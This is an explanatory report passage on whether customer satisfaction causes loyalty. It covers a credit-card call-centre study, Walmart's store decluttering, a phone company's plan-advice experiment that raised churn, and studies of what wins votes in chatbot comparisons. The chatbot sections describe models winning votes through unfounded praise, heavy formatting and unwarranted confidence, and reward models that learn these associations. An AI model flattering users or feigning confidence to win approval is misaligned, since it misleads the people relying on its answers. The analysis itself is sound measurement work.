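KemTek could also examine residual satisfaction, the part of overall satisfaction that a retailer's ratings of the 17 needs do not predict. If training works only through the listed needs, the residual should not change. If it rose by 0.25 in Spain, this would mean, at face value, that about 44% of the 0.57 gain came through something not on KemTek's list.

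This is a problem for driver analysis, which can divide credit only among the attributes in the survey. If Spanish retailers were responding to, say, a feeling that KemTek now took them seriously, the importance scores for the 17 needs could not have shown it. A firm that saw only the ratings might have credited the whole gain to the five targeted needs and paid for the same training elsewhere, but left out whatever else had helped in Spain.

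Unstable regression weights matter less for predicting the total gain in satisfaction than for ranking the needs. In the hotel example, the weights of cleanliness and staff changed completely between surveys but added up to about 0.52 both times, so both surveys give the same predicted gain if cleanliness and staff improve equally. In Spain, the targeted and related needs rise by similar amounts, so the predicted total is fairly stable even if the separate weights are not.

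Random error in the ratings is a more serious concern because it can create a residual even when the list of needs is complete. Suppose satisfaction depends on a single need with a true weight of 0.8, and ratings of that need have a reliability of 0.6. A regression will then estimate the weight as only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If training raises the need by 0.5, satisfaction rises by 0.40, but the regression predicts a rise of 0.24. The remaining 0.16 looks like the effect of something missing from the list. Some of the 0.25 in Spain could have arisen this way.

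The countries may differ in this way because local staff have more freedom in Spain. Staff who can decide how to treat a retailer may fix problems that the training didn't cover, which would account for both the related needs and the residual. But a comparison of two countries couldn't establish this, because the countries might also differ in their retailers, their competitors and how people answer surveys, and any of these could produce the same table. A better test would give staff more freedom in some cities than in others within one country.

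### Whether satisfied customers stay

A programme like KemTek's aims to raise satisfaction, which firms usually want as a means to something else, such as keeping customers. Huang and Sudhir (2021), in *The Causal Effect of Service Satisfaction on Customer Loyalty*, estimated how much satisfaction contributes to customer retention at a large credit-card company. Their data cover about 42,000 customers who phoned the company in January 2009 and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Over the next 18 months, 9% of the cards were cancelled, either by the customer or by the company for inactivity.

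Satisfied and dissatisfied callers differ in many ways that could affect whether they stay. For example, some are dissatisfied because the company has just refused them a lower interest rate, and they may leave because of that refusal. Huang and Sudhir therefore used an instrumental variable, the method from the ice cream example that relies only on changes unrelated to the hidden influences. The phone system gives each caller the next suitable agent who becomes free, so whether a caller gets a good agent is mostly luck. Huang and Sudhir measured each agent's quality by the average rating the agent received from other customers between March and November 2008.

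Callers whose agent had an average rating one point higher gave ratings 0.57 points higher, and their attrition was 1.32 percentage points lower. If the agent affects attrition only through satisfaction, one more point of satisfaction lowers attrition by an estimated 1.32 / 0.57 = 2.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall rate. An ordinary regression gives 1.2 percentage points.

The ordinary regression gave the lower figure even for willingness to recommend the card, which people rated from 1 to 10 in the same survey as their satisfaction. One more point of satisfaction went with 1.2 more points of willingness by that method, and 1.9 by the instrumental method. Marketing researchers usually worry about the opposite error, in which a person's general mood affects both ratings and exaggerates the connection between satisfaction and loyalty. Huang and Sudhir conclude that random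 error in the satisfaction ratings, or some omitted influence, weakens the measured relationship by more than mood strengthens it.

The estimate for attrition is much less certain than the one for recommendations. Its standard error is 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 4.5. That range includes the ordinary regression's estimate of 1.2, so the evidence that satisfaction reduces attrition is stronger than the evidence that the effect is twice that size.

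The method could also fail if good agents keep customers in ways other than satisfying them, for example by explaining a benefit the customers didn't know about or by talking them out of cancelling. About 3% of the calls were requests to cancel, and 60% of those customers left. Huang and Sudhir tested their measure of skill against two alternatives, the agent's average rating in later months and the average for each type of call, and found no conflict. But all three come from ratings of the same agents, so if skill affects attrition directly, all three are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Only about 5% of customers typically answer the survey, and the company did not share data on the rest.

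The study also shows that explained variation can be a misleading guide to what is worth changing. Satisfaction with the call explained 28% of the variation in willingness to recommend but only 0.2% of the variation in attrition, so an importance score for attrition would put satisfaction close to zero. Yet replacing one of the weakest agents with one of the best, a difference of 0.4 points in satisfaction, would bring in an estimated $15.10 more profit per customer, and Huang and Sudhir put the extra cost at around $3 a call. Attrition has many causes that a company can't control, so improving one it can control may be profitable even if that cause explains little of the variation.

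### A randomized trial with phone customers

The call-centre study starts from existing differences in satisfaction. *Evaluating Causal Relationships Between Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty in Consumer Mobility Services* (McKenzie, 2022) shows how hard it can be for a company to find a way to raise satisfaction. In a twelve-month trial, McKenzie randomly assigned treatments to 35,000 mobile phone subscribers in Canada, where providers spend almost 15% of their revenue on keeping customers.

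McKenzie chose three perceptions that earlier research had linked to satisfaction: value for money, quality of service, and frustration with marketing messages. He designed one treatment for each and tried them separately and in combination. Each month he recorded who had left, and at the end he measured satisfaction.

As before, customers with better perceptions were also more satisfied, but the trial did not establish that any of the treatments raised satisfaction. Sending fewer marketing messages did make customers less frustrated with the messages, which was the driver that treatment targeted.

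Customers who received both fewer messages and a discount were more likely to stay, and McKenzie calculates that offering both more widely would pay for itself. A discount gives people a reason to stay whether or not they like the company more. If the company had looked only at its satisfaction survey, it would have had no reason to keep offering the combination.

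## Two interventions that failed: Walmart's store redesign and a phone company's plan advice

McKenzie's trial could not establish that any of its treatments raised satisfaction. Walmart reported higher satisfaction after it redesigned its stores, but its sales fell. A South American phone company offered customers plan advice that should have helped keep them, but more of them left. Walmart's case is much weaker evidence about causes, because Walmart changed many things at once during a recession, while the phone company ran a randomized experiment.

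### What Walmart changed

Walmart launched Project Impact in late 2008 to make its US stores cleaner and easier to shop in. According to The CMO Survey's *CMO Insights*, the company was polling more than a million customers a month, and the project focused on changes it expected to improve satisfaction, including wider, less cluttered aisles. Consumerist's *Walmart Declutters Aisles Per Customers' Request, Then Loses $1.85 Billion In Sales* is more critical of the research. Walmart asked shoppers "Would you like Walmart to be less cluttered?" and they said yes. A critic complained that the company had chosen the answer first and then asked customers to agree with it. Shoppers might also have answered differently if Walmart had asked whether they would give up a favourite brand of coffee for clearer aisles.

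Walmart removed the pallets of goods from "Action Alley", a main store aisle, slimmed the displays at the ends of other aisles and lowered the shelves. It also reduced the number of products it stocked, by about 9% according to Clifford (2011) in the New York Times report *Luring shoppers, with clutter*. Just Food, citing Planet Retail data, gives about 15% for the large Supercenters. Springer (2010), in *The Wal-Mart Paradox*, describes the scheme behind the cuts, which gave more space to categories with strong growth prospects and removed brands and sizes from slower ones. Walmart planned to remodel 500 to 600 stores a year and convert the whole US chain within five years.

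### Satisfaction rose and sales fell

"They loved the experience," William Simon, the head of Walmart's US division, told a conference. "They just bought less." Clifford, who reported the remark, also wrote that satisfaction scores "soared" but gave no figures. Comparable sales, which compare sales at stores open for at least a year with the year before, fell by 1.8% in the three months to July 2010, the fifth quarterly fall in a row. By March 2011 the run had reached seven quarters, and Bustillo (2011) called it the company's worst US sales slump ever in *With Sales Flabby, Wal-Mart Turns to Its Core*.

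Walmart reversed course in stages. In August 2010 Simon announced that goods had returned to Action Alley and that thousands of products would follow. In 2011 the company said it would bring back about 8,500 items, or 11% in an average store, according to RTTNews' *Wal-Mart Plans To Bring Back 8,500 Products To Boost Sales*. It also dismissed or reassigned the executives who had devised the cleaner stores, according to *Stuff Piled in the Aisle?* (2011), a longer version of Clifford's report. The finance chief, Charles Holley, said the company had "just overreacted."

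The often-repeated figure of $1.85 billion for what decluttering cost Walmart is an estimate by one commentator, Phil Terry. It equals about 2.6% of the US division's $71.11 billion in sales for a single quarter, so it isn't absurd. But the estimate depends on what Walmart would have sold without the project, which nobody knows.

### Other explanations for the fall

The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the story, in which the redesign caused the fall in sales. If the quarter to July 2010 was the fifth in a row with a fall, the first was the quarter to July 2009. Shortly before that quarter's results, only about 300 stores were thought to have the full new design, according to Drug Store News' *Walmart's remodeling effort makes notable Q1 impact*. That is too few to drag down a chain so large that converting it would take five years at 500 or more stores a year. Sales that quarter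 were also being compared with mid-2008, when government stimulus cheques had lifted them, and Walmart expected the cheques' absence to take one to two percentage points off its growth.

Walmart also had control stores. Eduardo Castro-Wright, who then ran the US division, said in 2009 that sales in the converted stores were "outperforming the respective control groups" and that customer scores were growing twice as fast there. This comparison is the closest Walmart came to the one between cities in the KemTek example, and it contradicts the claim that tidier stores sell less. The evidence is weak because Castro-Wright was promoting the project and gave no sales figures, and a newly refitted store may attract curious shoppers for a while. CBS News reported that Simon, too, credited the project at the time with helping Walmart to increase sales by 6.8% while holding 1.2% less inventory.

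Both accounts could be right if the new layout helped sales and the smaller range hurt them. A comparison with control stores would miss the harm if Walmart had cut the range in those stores as well. As early as October 2009, invidis' *Walmart's Project Impact cleaning up stores but hurting sales* (2009) cited a trade-press report that displaying less merchandise had slowed sales in some categories. According to SupplyChainBrain, Simon told investors in March 2010 that customers who couldn't find their favourite brands were more likely to shop elsewhere, even if they didn't end up buying the item in question. Dropping one brand could therefore lose Walmart sales of other products too.

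Castro-Wright told analysts that Walmart had also slowed its temporary price cuts in 2009 while it introduced the new merchandising, just as competitors were lowering their prices. Simon told Bustillo that the remodelled stores were "gorgeous" but cost more, which made it harder to keep prices low. Walmart then tried deep price cuts in May and June 2010. Simon said these improved shoppers' impression of its prices, a second measure of customer opinion, but did not bring the sales the company had hoped for.

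Castro-Wright called unemployment "a major part" of the shortfall. He said that the quarter of stores in areas with the lowest unemployment were doing 2.5% better than the others. If he meant 2.5 percentage points of growth, and the gap held through July, when comparable sales were down 1.8% overall, sales would have been about level in the low-unemployment areas and down about 2.4% elsewhere. Unemployment could account for much of the fall on those figures, but level sales are still much worse than the 3.6% growth of early 2009.

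The reversal doesn't settle the matter either. NACS, a trade association, reported Simon's claim that putting goods back in Action Alley had already increased customer traffic in July 2010. But comparable sales excluding fuel still fell 1.1% in the last quarter of that financial year, and Walmart was also changing its prices, advertising and product range.

Two consultants quoted by Clifford, Paco Underhill and Ben DiSanti, think the tidiness itself did harm, because shoppers take piles of goods as a sign of low prices. Clifford also reports that Dollar General raised its shelves to 78 inches and that its sales per square foot rose from $165 in 2007 to $201 in 2010. But the recession could have sent more people to dollar stores regardless of shelf height, and Family Dollar, another discount chain, was clearing its aisles at the time. The case against cutting the product range is stronger,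 since Walmart's own executives admitted that some cuts had gone too far and began to reverse them while still defending the new layout.

### Satisfaction and share of spending

Customers can like a shop more and yet spend a smaller share of their money there. Keiningham, Aksoy and colleagues (2011) use Walmart as their example in *Customer Loyalty Isn't Enough. Grow Your Share of Wallet*. "Share of wallet" is the percentage of a customer's spending in a category that goes to one firm. Holley said that Walmart's customers were mostly still coming but had "started doing some more shopping elsewhere".

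Keiningham and colleagues followed more than 17,000 consumers in nine countries for two years. Changes in a customer's satisfaction, or in willingness to recommend a firm, had a correlation of only 0.1 with changes in share of wallet. They propose to predict the share from how the customer ranks the firm among the firms they use:

share = (1 − rank / (n + 1)) × (2 / n)

Here n is the number of firms the customer uses. Someone who shops at two stores and ranks Walmart second is predicted to spend 33% there. If Walmart becomes more pleasant but the shopper still prefers the other store, the rank and the predicted share stay the same. The predicted share can also fall, as it might for a shopper who ranks Walmart first of two stores and is predicted to spend 67% there. If Walmart stops selling something this shopper needs and they add a third store, the prediction drops to 50%, even if they still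 rank Walmart first and like it more than before.

Changes in the formula's score correlated at 0.8 with changes in share of wallet. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that raising a firm's rank would raise its share. Two of the paper's authors also worked for Ipsos Loyalty, a firm that advises companies on such things. The correlation of 0.1 doesn't prove that satisfaction is unimportant, because a change between two surveys contains the random errors of both, which weakens any correlation. In the credit-card study, satisfaction appeared to reduce attrition even though it explained only 0.2% of the variation.

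Walmart has since done well commercially while scoring low on customer satisfaction. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Walmart Hit by Rock-Bottom Customer Satisfaction* (2025) reported that Walmart came last among big-box stores in a 2024 survey, with 73 out of 100 against Target's 80. McIntyre's *Walmart Hammered in New Quality Study* (2026) reported another poor rating alongside standout earnings.

Walmart would not have learned of the fall in sales from its satisfaction scores, whatever the cause of the fall. It found out because it records its sales, as every shop does. A chatbot developer who collects votes but doesn't measure whether users finish their tasks has no equivalent figure to check.

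### Advice to phone customers

Phone companies know that customers who keep exceeding their plan's allowance are more likely to leave. An obvious response is to tell them about a plan that would cost them less. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) tested this with the second largest of three mobile providers in a South American market.

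The customers paid for a fixed amount of credit each month and received a bonus on top. Someone who paid $30 might get $40 of credit. Customers who used up their credit could buy more, but without a bonus, so a heavy user on a small plan paid more than necessary. The customers in the experiment had plans of about $38 a month and were spending about $113. All of them would have paid less in each of the previous three months on at least one of the two largest plans, which cost $47 and $63.

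The researchers randomly assigned 54,089 customers to receive a phone call recommending one of these plans and 10,058 to receive no call. Customers who accepted within a month got an extra $15 of credit in each of the next three months. None of the customers had a contract that prevented them from leaving.

Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the advice group left, compared with 6.4% of the control group, a difference of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval about 3.0 to 4.2). The campaign therefore lost the company roughly 1,900 customers. Those who stayed spent no more than comparable customers in the control group.

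Only 828 people, or 1.5% of the advice group, accepted the offer. Of these, 5.9% left, compared with 6.4% of the control group and 10.1% of those who refused. The customers who accepted were probably more loyal to begin with, since people already thinking of leaving had little reason to accept a new plan. Comparing only those who accepted with the control group would therefore have made the campaign look like a success. Random assignment makes the control group comparable to the full advice group, including everyone who refused.

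### Why the advice backfired

Ascarza and colleagues give two explanations. One is that many customers stay with a company out of inertia, and the call made them think about changing. If so, the call should also have led people to change plans without being paid for it, and it did. Of those who refused the offer, 8.2% later switched plans, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The people who refused were not a random group, but so few accepted that this matters little. Even if all 828 who accepted would otherwise have stayed on their old plans, 8.1% of the full advice group would have switched.

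The other explanation is that the call drew customers' attention to how much they had been overspending. The evidence for this is less direct. The advice did more harm among customers whose spending varied a lot or had been falling, as one might expect if it made them look back at their bills. But customers with erratic bills could also have had other reasons to react badly.

To check whether customers left simply because they disliked hearing from the company, Ascarza and colleagues looked at another of its campaigns, which offered a cheaper handset by text message to customers who agreed to an 18-month contract. Among those who refused, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a text is less intrusive than a call, and these customers rarely left anyway, so a sales call for a more expensive plan may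 still have annoyed people or made them suspicious. The researchers also had no data on satisfaction and could not see whether the people who left had joined a competitor.

The experiment does not show that a better-suited plan makes customers leave. About 3.4% of the advice group moved to one of the recommended plans, compared with 1.5% of the control group, so the campaign hardly changed how many people had a suitable plan. It did change how many people had received a call about their plan. Whatever a company does to move customers to a better plan may have effects of its own. Training a chatbot to be warmer can have side effects in the same way.

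Advice can work in other circumstances. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* describes a field experiment in which a cloud-computing provider gave 366 of 2,673 new customers guidance on basic features. The guidance halved the number who left in the first week, and the customers who received it asked about 20% fewer questions. New customers have something to learn and have not yet formed habits that a call could disturb. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* found that contacting customers likely to leave increased their value to the firm by 2.1%, or by 6.4% if the firm also contacted their friends.

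### Predicting who will leave and whom an offer will keep

Companies usually aim such campaigns at the customers most likely to leave. They estimate each customer's risk, but they need to know the effect of acting:

risk = P(leaves without the offer)

effect = P(leaves with the offer) − P(leaves without the offer)

Suppose one customer is moving abroad and has a 90% chance of leaving with or without a discount. Another has a 20% chance, which a discount would cut to 8%. Even a perfectly accurate model of who will leave would rank the first customer higher, and the company would waste money on a discount that has no effect. The company can estimate risk from past records of who left, but it can't observe the same customer both with and without the offer. To estimate the offer's effect, it has to compare similar customers, preferably after choosing at random who gets the offer.

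The plan-advice experiment allows both to be calculated for the same groups:

| Customers | Left without advice | Left with advice | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending | 6.1% | 8.8% | +2.7 |
| Variable spending | 6.7% | 11.5% | +4.8 |
| Rising spending | 6.6% | 9.0% | +2.4 |
| Falling spending | 6.3% | 10.9% | +4.6 |

Without the advice, customers with falling spending were no more likely to leave than those with rising spending, but the advice did almost twice as much harm to the customers with falling spending. The control group also did not show the link between overspending and leaving that had inspired the campaign. Control customers who overspent by more than $60 a month left at the same rate as those who overspent by less, 6.4%. This may be because everyone in the experiment was overspending, so there were no customers on well-matched plans to compare them with.

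Ascarza and colleagues also identified about 2,600 customers with both low variability and low overspending. In this group, 8.1% of those who received the advice left, compared with 8.8% of those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the advice helped, but the company could have tried the advice again on this group without expecting the losses it suffered elsewhere.

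A score that predicts which chatbot answers win is like the estimate of risk, in that a developer can't use it to work out what adding bold text would change. The effect of bold text may also vary between kinds of question, as the effect of advice varied between customers, so an average effect of zero could hide a gain on some questions and a loss on others.

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, turned the distinction into a method for choosing which customers should receive an offer. The firm makes the offer to a random part of a pilot sample. A statistical model then estimates how the offer's effect depends on customers' characteristics and past behaviour, and the firm sends the offer to the remaining customers it is expected to influence most. Ascarza tried this with a North American membership organisation that added a gift to its renewal letters, and with a Middle Eastern phone company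 that texted customers an offer of extra credit. The customers at highest risk of leaving were often not the ones the offers influenced.

According to the American Marketing Association's award committee, choosing customers by how sensitive they were to the offer instead of how likely they were to leave reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Ascarza used the trial data to estimate what would have happened under each rule. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased the number who left.

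Keeping the most customers may not earn a firm the most money, because some customers are worth more than others and retention offers cost money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the estimated effect of an offer on the firm's profit, after subtracting the offer's cost.

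## What wins votes when people compare chatbots

Large studies of chatbot votes are more like a driver analysis than like the phone company's experiment, because the researchers don't change the answers. Of these studies, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, portrays voters most favourably. Prolific concludes that people reward substance far more than flattery, and that longer answers have no advantage.

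### Taste wins and cheap wins

Prolific recruits participants for research and sells human evaluations of AI. In its HUMAINE study, a participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, compares the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then picks an overall winner. The data cover 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and include 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

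A language model scored the conversations on 14 features, including how far the answer achieved the user's goal (Prolific's measure of substance) and how much unfounded praise it contained (its measure of sycophancy). Prolific counts a "taste win" when the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when the less effective answer wins and is longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumber cheap wins by 2.49 to 1 (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60).

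If voters guessed, the ratio of wins for more effective answers to wins for less effective but longer or more flattering ones might not be 1 to 1. Suppose one answer is more effective in each of 100 pairs. The less effective answer is longer or more flattering in 40 pairs, and the two answers are equally long and flattering in the other 60. If voters toss coins, the more effective answer wins 50 pairs. The less effective answer also wins 50, but only 20 of those wins count, because in the other 30 it had no advantage in length or flattery. The ratio is 2.5 to 1, although nobody read the answers. Prolific doesn't say how much longer an answer must be to count as longer, so readers can't work out what ratio guessing would produce.

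The ratio also leaves out most of the votes. According to Prolific, the share of contests "decided on surface" rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026, while the gap between taste wins and cheap wins narrowed from about 10 percentage points to about 6. If "decided on surface" means a cheap win, taste wins fell from about 17% of votes to 15%, the ratio fell from about 2.5 to 1.7, and roughly three quarters of votes were neither kind of win. Prolific attributes the trend to models becoming more alike in substance, so that more contests are decided by length or flattery.

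### Flattering answers and flattering models

Prolific's odds ratios are better evidence, because they use all 49,383 votes for which it has content scores. Each one is the factor by which an answer's odds of winning change when its lead over its opponent on some feature grows by one standard deviation. Prolific calculates them in two ways:

pooled: log odds that A wins = b × (A's score − B's score)

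within-model: log odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + b × (A's score − B's score)

The odds ratio is e^b in both the pooled and within-model versions. The pooled version ignores which models wrote the answers. The within-model version includes each model's Bradley-Terry strength, so b measures whether a model does better than usual against a given opponent when its answer is more flattering than usual.

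| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The last column uses the within-model ratio and a lead of one standard deviation. Substance wins more votes than sycophancy by either method, and greater length slightly reduces votes.

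Odds ratios multiply, so comparing their sizes requires logarithms. For sycophancy, ln 1.12 / ln 1.33 = 0.113 / 0.285, or about 0.4. So about 40% of the pooled effect remains after the regression controls for model strength, and the other 60% reflects which models are sycophantic. For substance, 62% remains.

Prolific attributes the extra 60% to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but such models would make the pooled ratio lower than the within-model ratio, because flattering answers would often come from models that lose anyway. The pooled ratio is higher, so the models with higher sycophancy scores tended to win more. This is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models that rely on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking. The language model may have counted some of the warmth of popular models as sycophancy.

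The difference between the two ratios matters for training because a reward model normally receives only the text of an answer, not the name of the model that wrote it. If a developer trains it on votes between many models, it learns the pooled association, which for sycophancy is 2.5 times as large as the within-model one. Training on pairs of answers from the same model would avoid this, but the reward model would still learn the smaller association between sycophancy and votes, which hardly changes when Prolific controls for substance.

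Engagement and fitting the answer to the user's situation also win votes within models, with odds ratios of 1.31 and 1.21. Prolific counts both as quality, partly because they still help after it controls for substance. Sycophancy also still helps after that control, but Prolific treats this as evidence that people reward flattery whether or not the answer is good. The difference is that sycophancy has almost no correlation with substance (0.04). Checking that correlation is a reasonable way to look for suspicious features, but it can't establish that an engaging answer serves the user better. Answers that expressed appropriate uncertainty did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91, so voters also seem to like unfounded confidence.

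### Votes that nobody could predict

Prolific also tried to predict individual votes from the conversations. Its models picked the winner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models using sentence embeddings, which summarise a text's meaning as a list of numbers, reached only 59%. Having a language model read both answers and name a winner changed accuracy by about one point, even when it had also read the voter's past reasoning.

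In another attempt, the researchers showed a language model which answers had won and asked it to explain why. They turned its explanations into features, such as citing named sources or committing to a recommendation, then had the answers scored on these features without revealing which had won. Adding these blind scores lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A diagnostic tool that asks a model to explain known winners could produce an equally convincing but useless list. Prolific suggests that close votes depend on whether an answer fitted the person's situation and committed to a recommendation, although its blind test included very similar features.

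Some votes may be unpredictable because people would choose differently if they saw the same pair again. Prolific plans to test this.

A single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five ratings that each participant gives, so people mostly record one general impression, as the halo effect would predict. This 65% and the 66% accuracy measure different things and have no reason to match, since guessing gives 50% accuracy but explains none of the variation. Prolific nevertheless thinks the match is probably not a coincidence. The general impression doesn't determine every rating, since in about 17% of votes the participant rated the losing model higher on at least one of the four dimensions.

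### Bold text in a French arena

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used software, rather than a language model's judgement, to measure five formatting features in answers from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Across 137,113 votes, bold text had the strongest association with winning. One more standard deviation of bold was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning (95% confidence interval 16.0% to 22.4%), or a 54% chance in an otherwise even match. The equivalent increases in odds were 9.1% for headers, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emoji, while code blocks had no clear association with winning.

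The figure for bold depends heavily on what else is in the regression:

| Regression | Change in odds per standard deviation of bold |
|---|---|
| Bold and model identity | +27.0% |
| Adding the other formatting features | +19.0% |
| Adding length and language as well | +11.0% |
| The same features without model identity | +29.1% |

The last two rows give the within-model and pooled estimates, from a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes. Bold's odds ratio is 1.11 within models and 1.291 pooled, and ln 1.11 / ln 1.291 is about 0.41. So roughly 59% of bold's pooled association reflects which models use bold, much the same share as for sycophancy in HUMAINE. Models that format more have higher ratings on compar:IA, with a correlation of 0.60. The gap between the two estimates is even larger for average sentence length, which went with 23.7% higher odds in the pooled estimate but only 2.3% in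 the within-model one.

Varied vocabulary had the strongest association with winning in the full regression, with 16.8% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in the number of different words per 50-word stretch. This could reflect style, or it could reflect content, since an answer that makes more specific points also needs more different words.

Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user had sent one message before voting, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had sent more. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that people may rely less on visible structure once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

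Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds of winning in the French data but did slightly worse in HUMAINE. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a similar ranking by the data company Scale AI, found a strong preference for longer answers. These results may differ partly because the benefit of extra length depends on how long an answer already is. In the French data, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. If people want more detail only up to a point, studies whose models differ in typical length will disagree even if their voters have the same tastes. HUMAINE participants complained of "walls of text" from some models but still chose those models for their content.

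### How Arena adjusts its rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues based their method on one used by Arena, the ranking site formerly called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the group that started it, introduced the adjustment in August 2024:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and the z terms compare their answers on length, headers, bold text and lists. This is the same kind of regression as Prolific's within-model version. Prolific uses it to find the effect of each feature, while Arena uses it to rank models by β, their strength after adjusting for style.

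Each feature's z starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 500 gives 20/1020, or 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33, because 20 extra tokens are a much larger share of a short answer. The regression then puts all four features on a common scale. In 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, which means 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. The coefficients for lists and headers were 0.031 and 0.024. The coefficient for bold was 0.019, or 2% higher odds, but it is not directly comparable with the French figure because compar:IA's researchers used the plain difference in bold, without dividing by the sum.

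Adjusting for length and formatting moved OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It would be fairer than the raw ranking if voters preferred longer answers only for their style, but if longer answers win because they are more complete, the adjustment removes deserved credit.

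Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing the French rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Adjusting the rankings for formatting lowered their correlation with all seven. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after adjusting for length and language too. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the adjustment brings the rankings closer to what models can do, even though the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

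In April 2025 Arena tried adding emoji and tone to the factors its rankings adjust for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the adjustment lowered the rank of xAI's Grok-3 and of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and want a rude answer.

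Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the style adjustment. The right adjustment differs by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added two adjustments for a new group of votes, which come from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. One corrects for an advantage to the model on the left, and the other corrects for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

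Since July 2026 Arena has also offered rankings from reward models trained on its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. Voters' tastes in style can therefore affect these rankings without any new votes.

### Whether substance means correct answers

HUMAINE's claim that voters reward substance depends on a language model's ratings of whether an answer achieved the user's goal. Random errors in the ratings probably don't explain why substance has a larger measured effect than sycophancy. Because the two scores are almost uncorrelated, random error multiplies each log odds ratio by roughly the square root of that score's reliability. For sycophancy's true effect to be as large as that of substance, its score would have to be only (0.113 / 0.247)² = 0.21 times as reliable.

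A bias that the language model shares with the voters would be more serious, because a preference for presentation would then look like a preference for substance, as it does with a halo effect. GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward bold text shows that language models can have such preferences. The user's messages might also influence the score. A user who writes "perfect, thanks" makes the answer look successful and is also likely to vote for it.

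One of Prolific's own results doesn't fit its conclusion well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but ranked in the bottom half with voters. Prolific says people found them careful and clinical, and preferred answers that felt "alive".

In July 2026, Arena tested correctness more directly by extracting more than 2 million checkable claims from real conversations and having AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. Across models, average truthfulness had only a weak positive correlation with votes, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. Arena now offers a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%.

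This doesn't refute Prolific, because truthfulness is only part of substance. A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, but that doesn't help the user. The result also compares models, so it doesn't show how people vote when they see one true and one false answer to the same question. But someone who asks about a drug dose or a tax deadline needs a correct answer, and Arena's result suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which model will give one. Arena attributes this to long answers full of facts, which can look comprehensive and win the vote while containing more errors.

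*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which errors are especially hard to spot. Users submitted their own data and compared two complete analyses, with charts, tables and conclusions. The study collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. In a regression with model identity and nine features of the analyses, the odds ratio for winning a vote, per standard deviation, was 1.68 for the number of figures, 1.58 for tables and 1.59 for running time. The number of words had no clear effect. Charts and tables may be real improvements to a data report, and longer runs may reflect more thorough work. Among the users who gave reasons, 61% chose "More complete" and 48% "More accurate".

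Sun and colleagues also asked three language models to judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better charts. The users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges did so in 68% to 78%. The comparison favours the judges, since they decided which report was more correct. With only 37 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the users runs from about 25% to 56%, so an even split is possible. Even then, if the judges were right about correctness, users valued a more correct analysis no more than better charts.

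The 500 pairs may also be unrepresentative. The report with more figures won 57.2% of the time across all the votes, but 69.7% of the time in this sample. That difference is far too large to be chance in a random sample, so the preference for charts over correctness may be weaker in the full data.

Prolific has a commercial reason to conclude that ordinary people have good taste, because it sells their judgements. Its figures may still be right, and it published several that count against its conclusion. It also warns developers not to train models on its ranking, since length and flattery are the easiest ways to raise a score. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*.

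The votes support a narrower claim than Prolific's: people reward answers that seem to do what they asked and, to a lesser extent, flattery and layout. How often those answers are correct depends on whether voters can recognise a correct answer.

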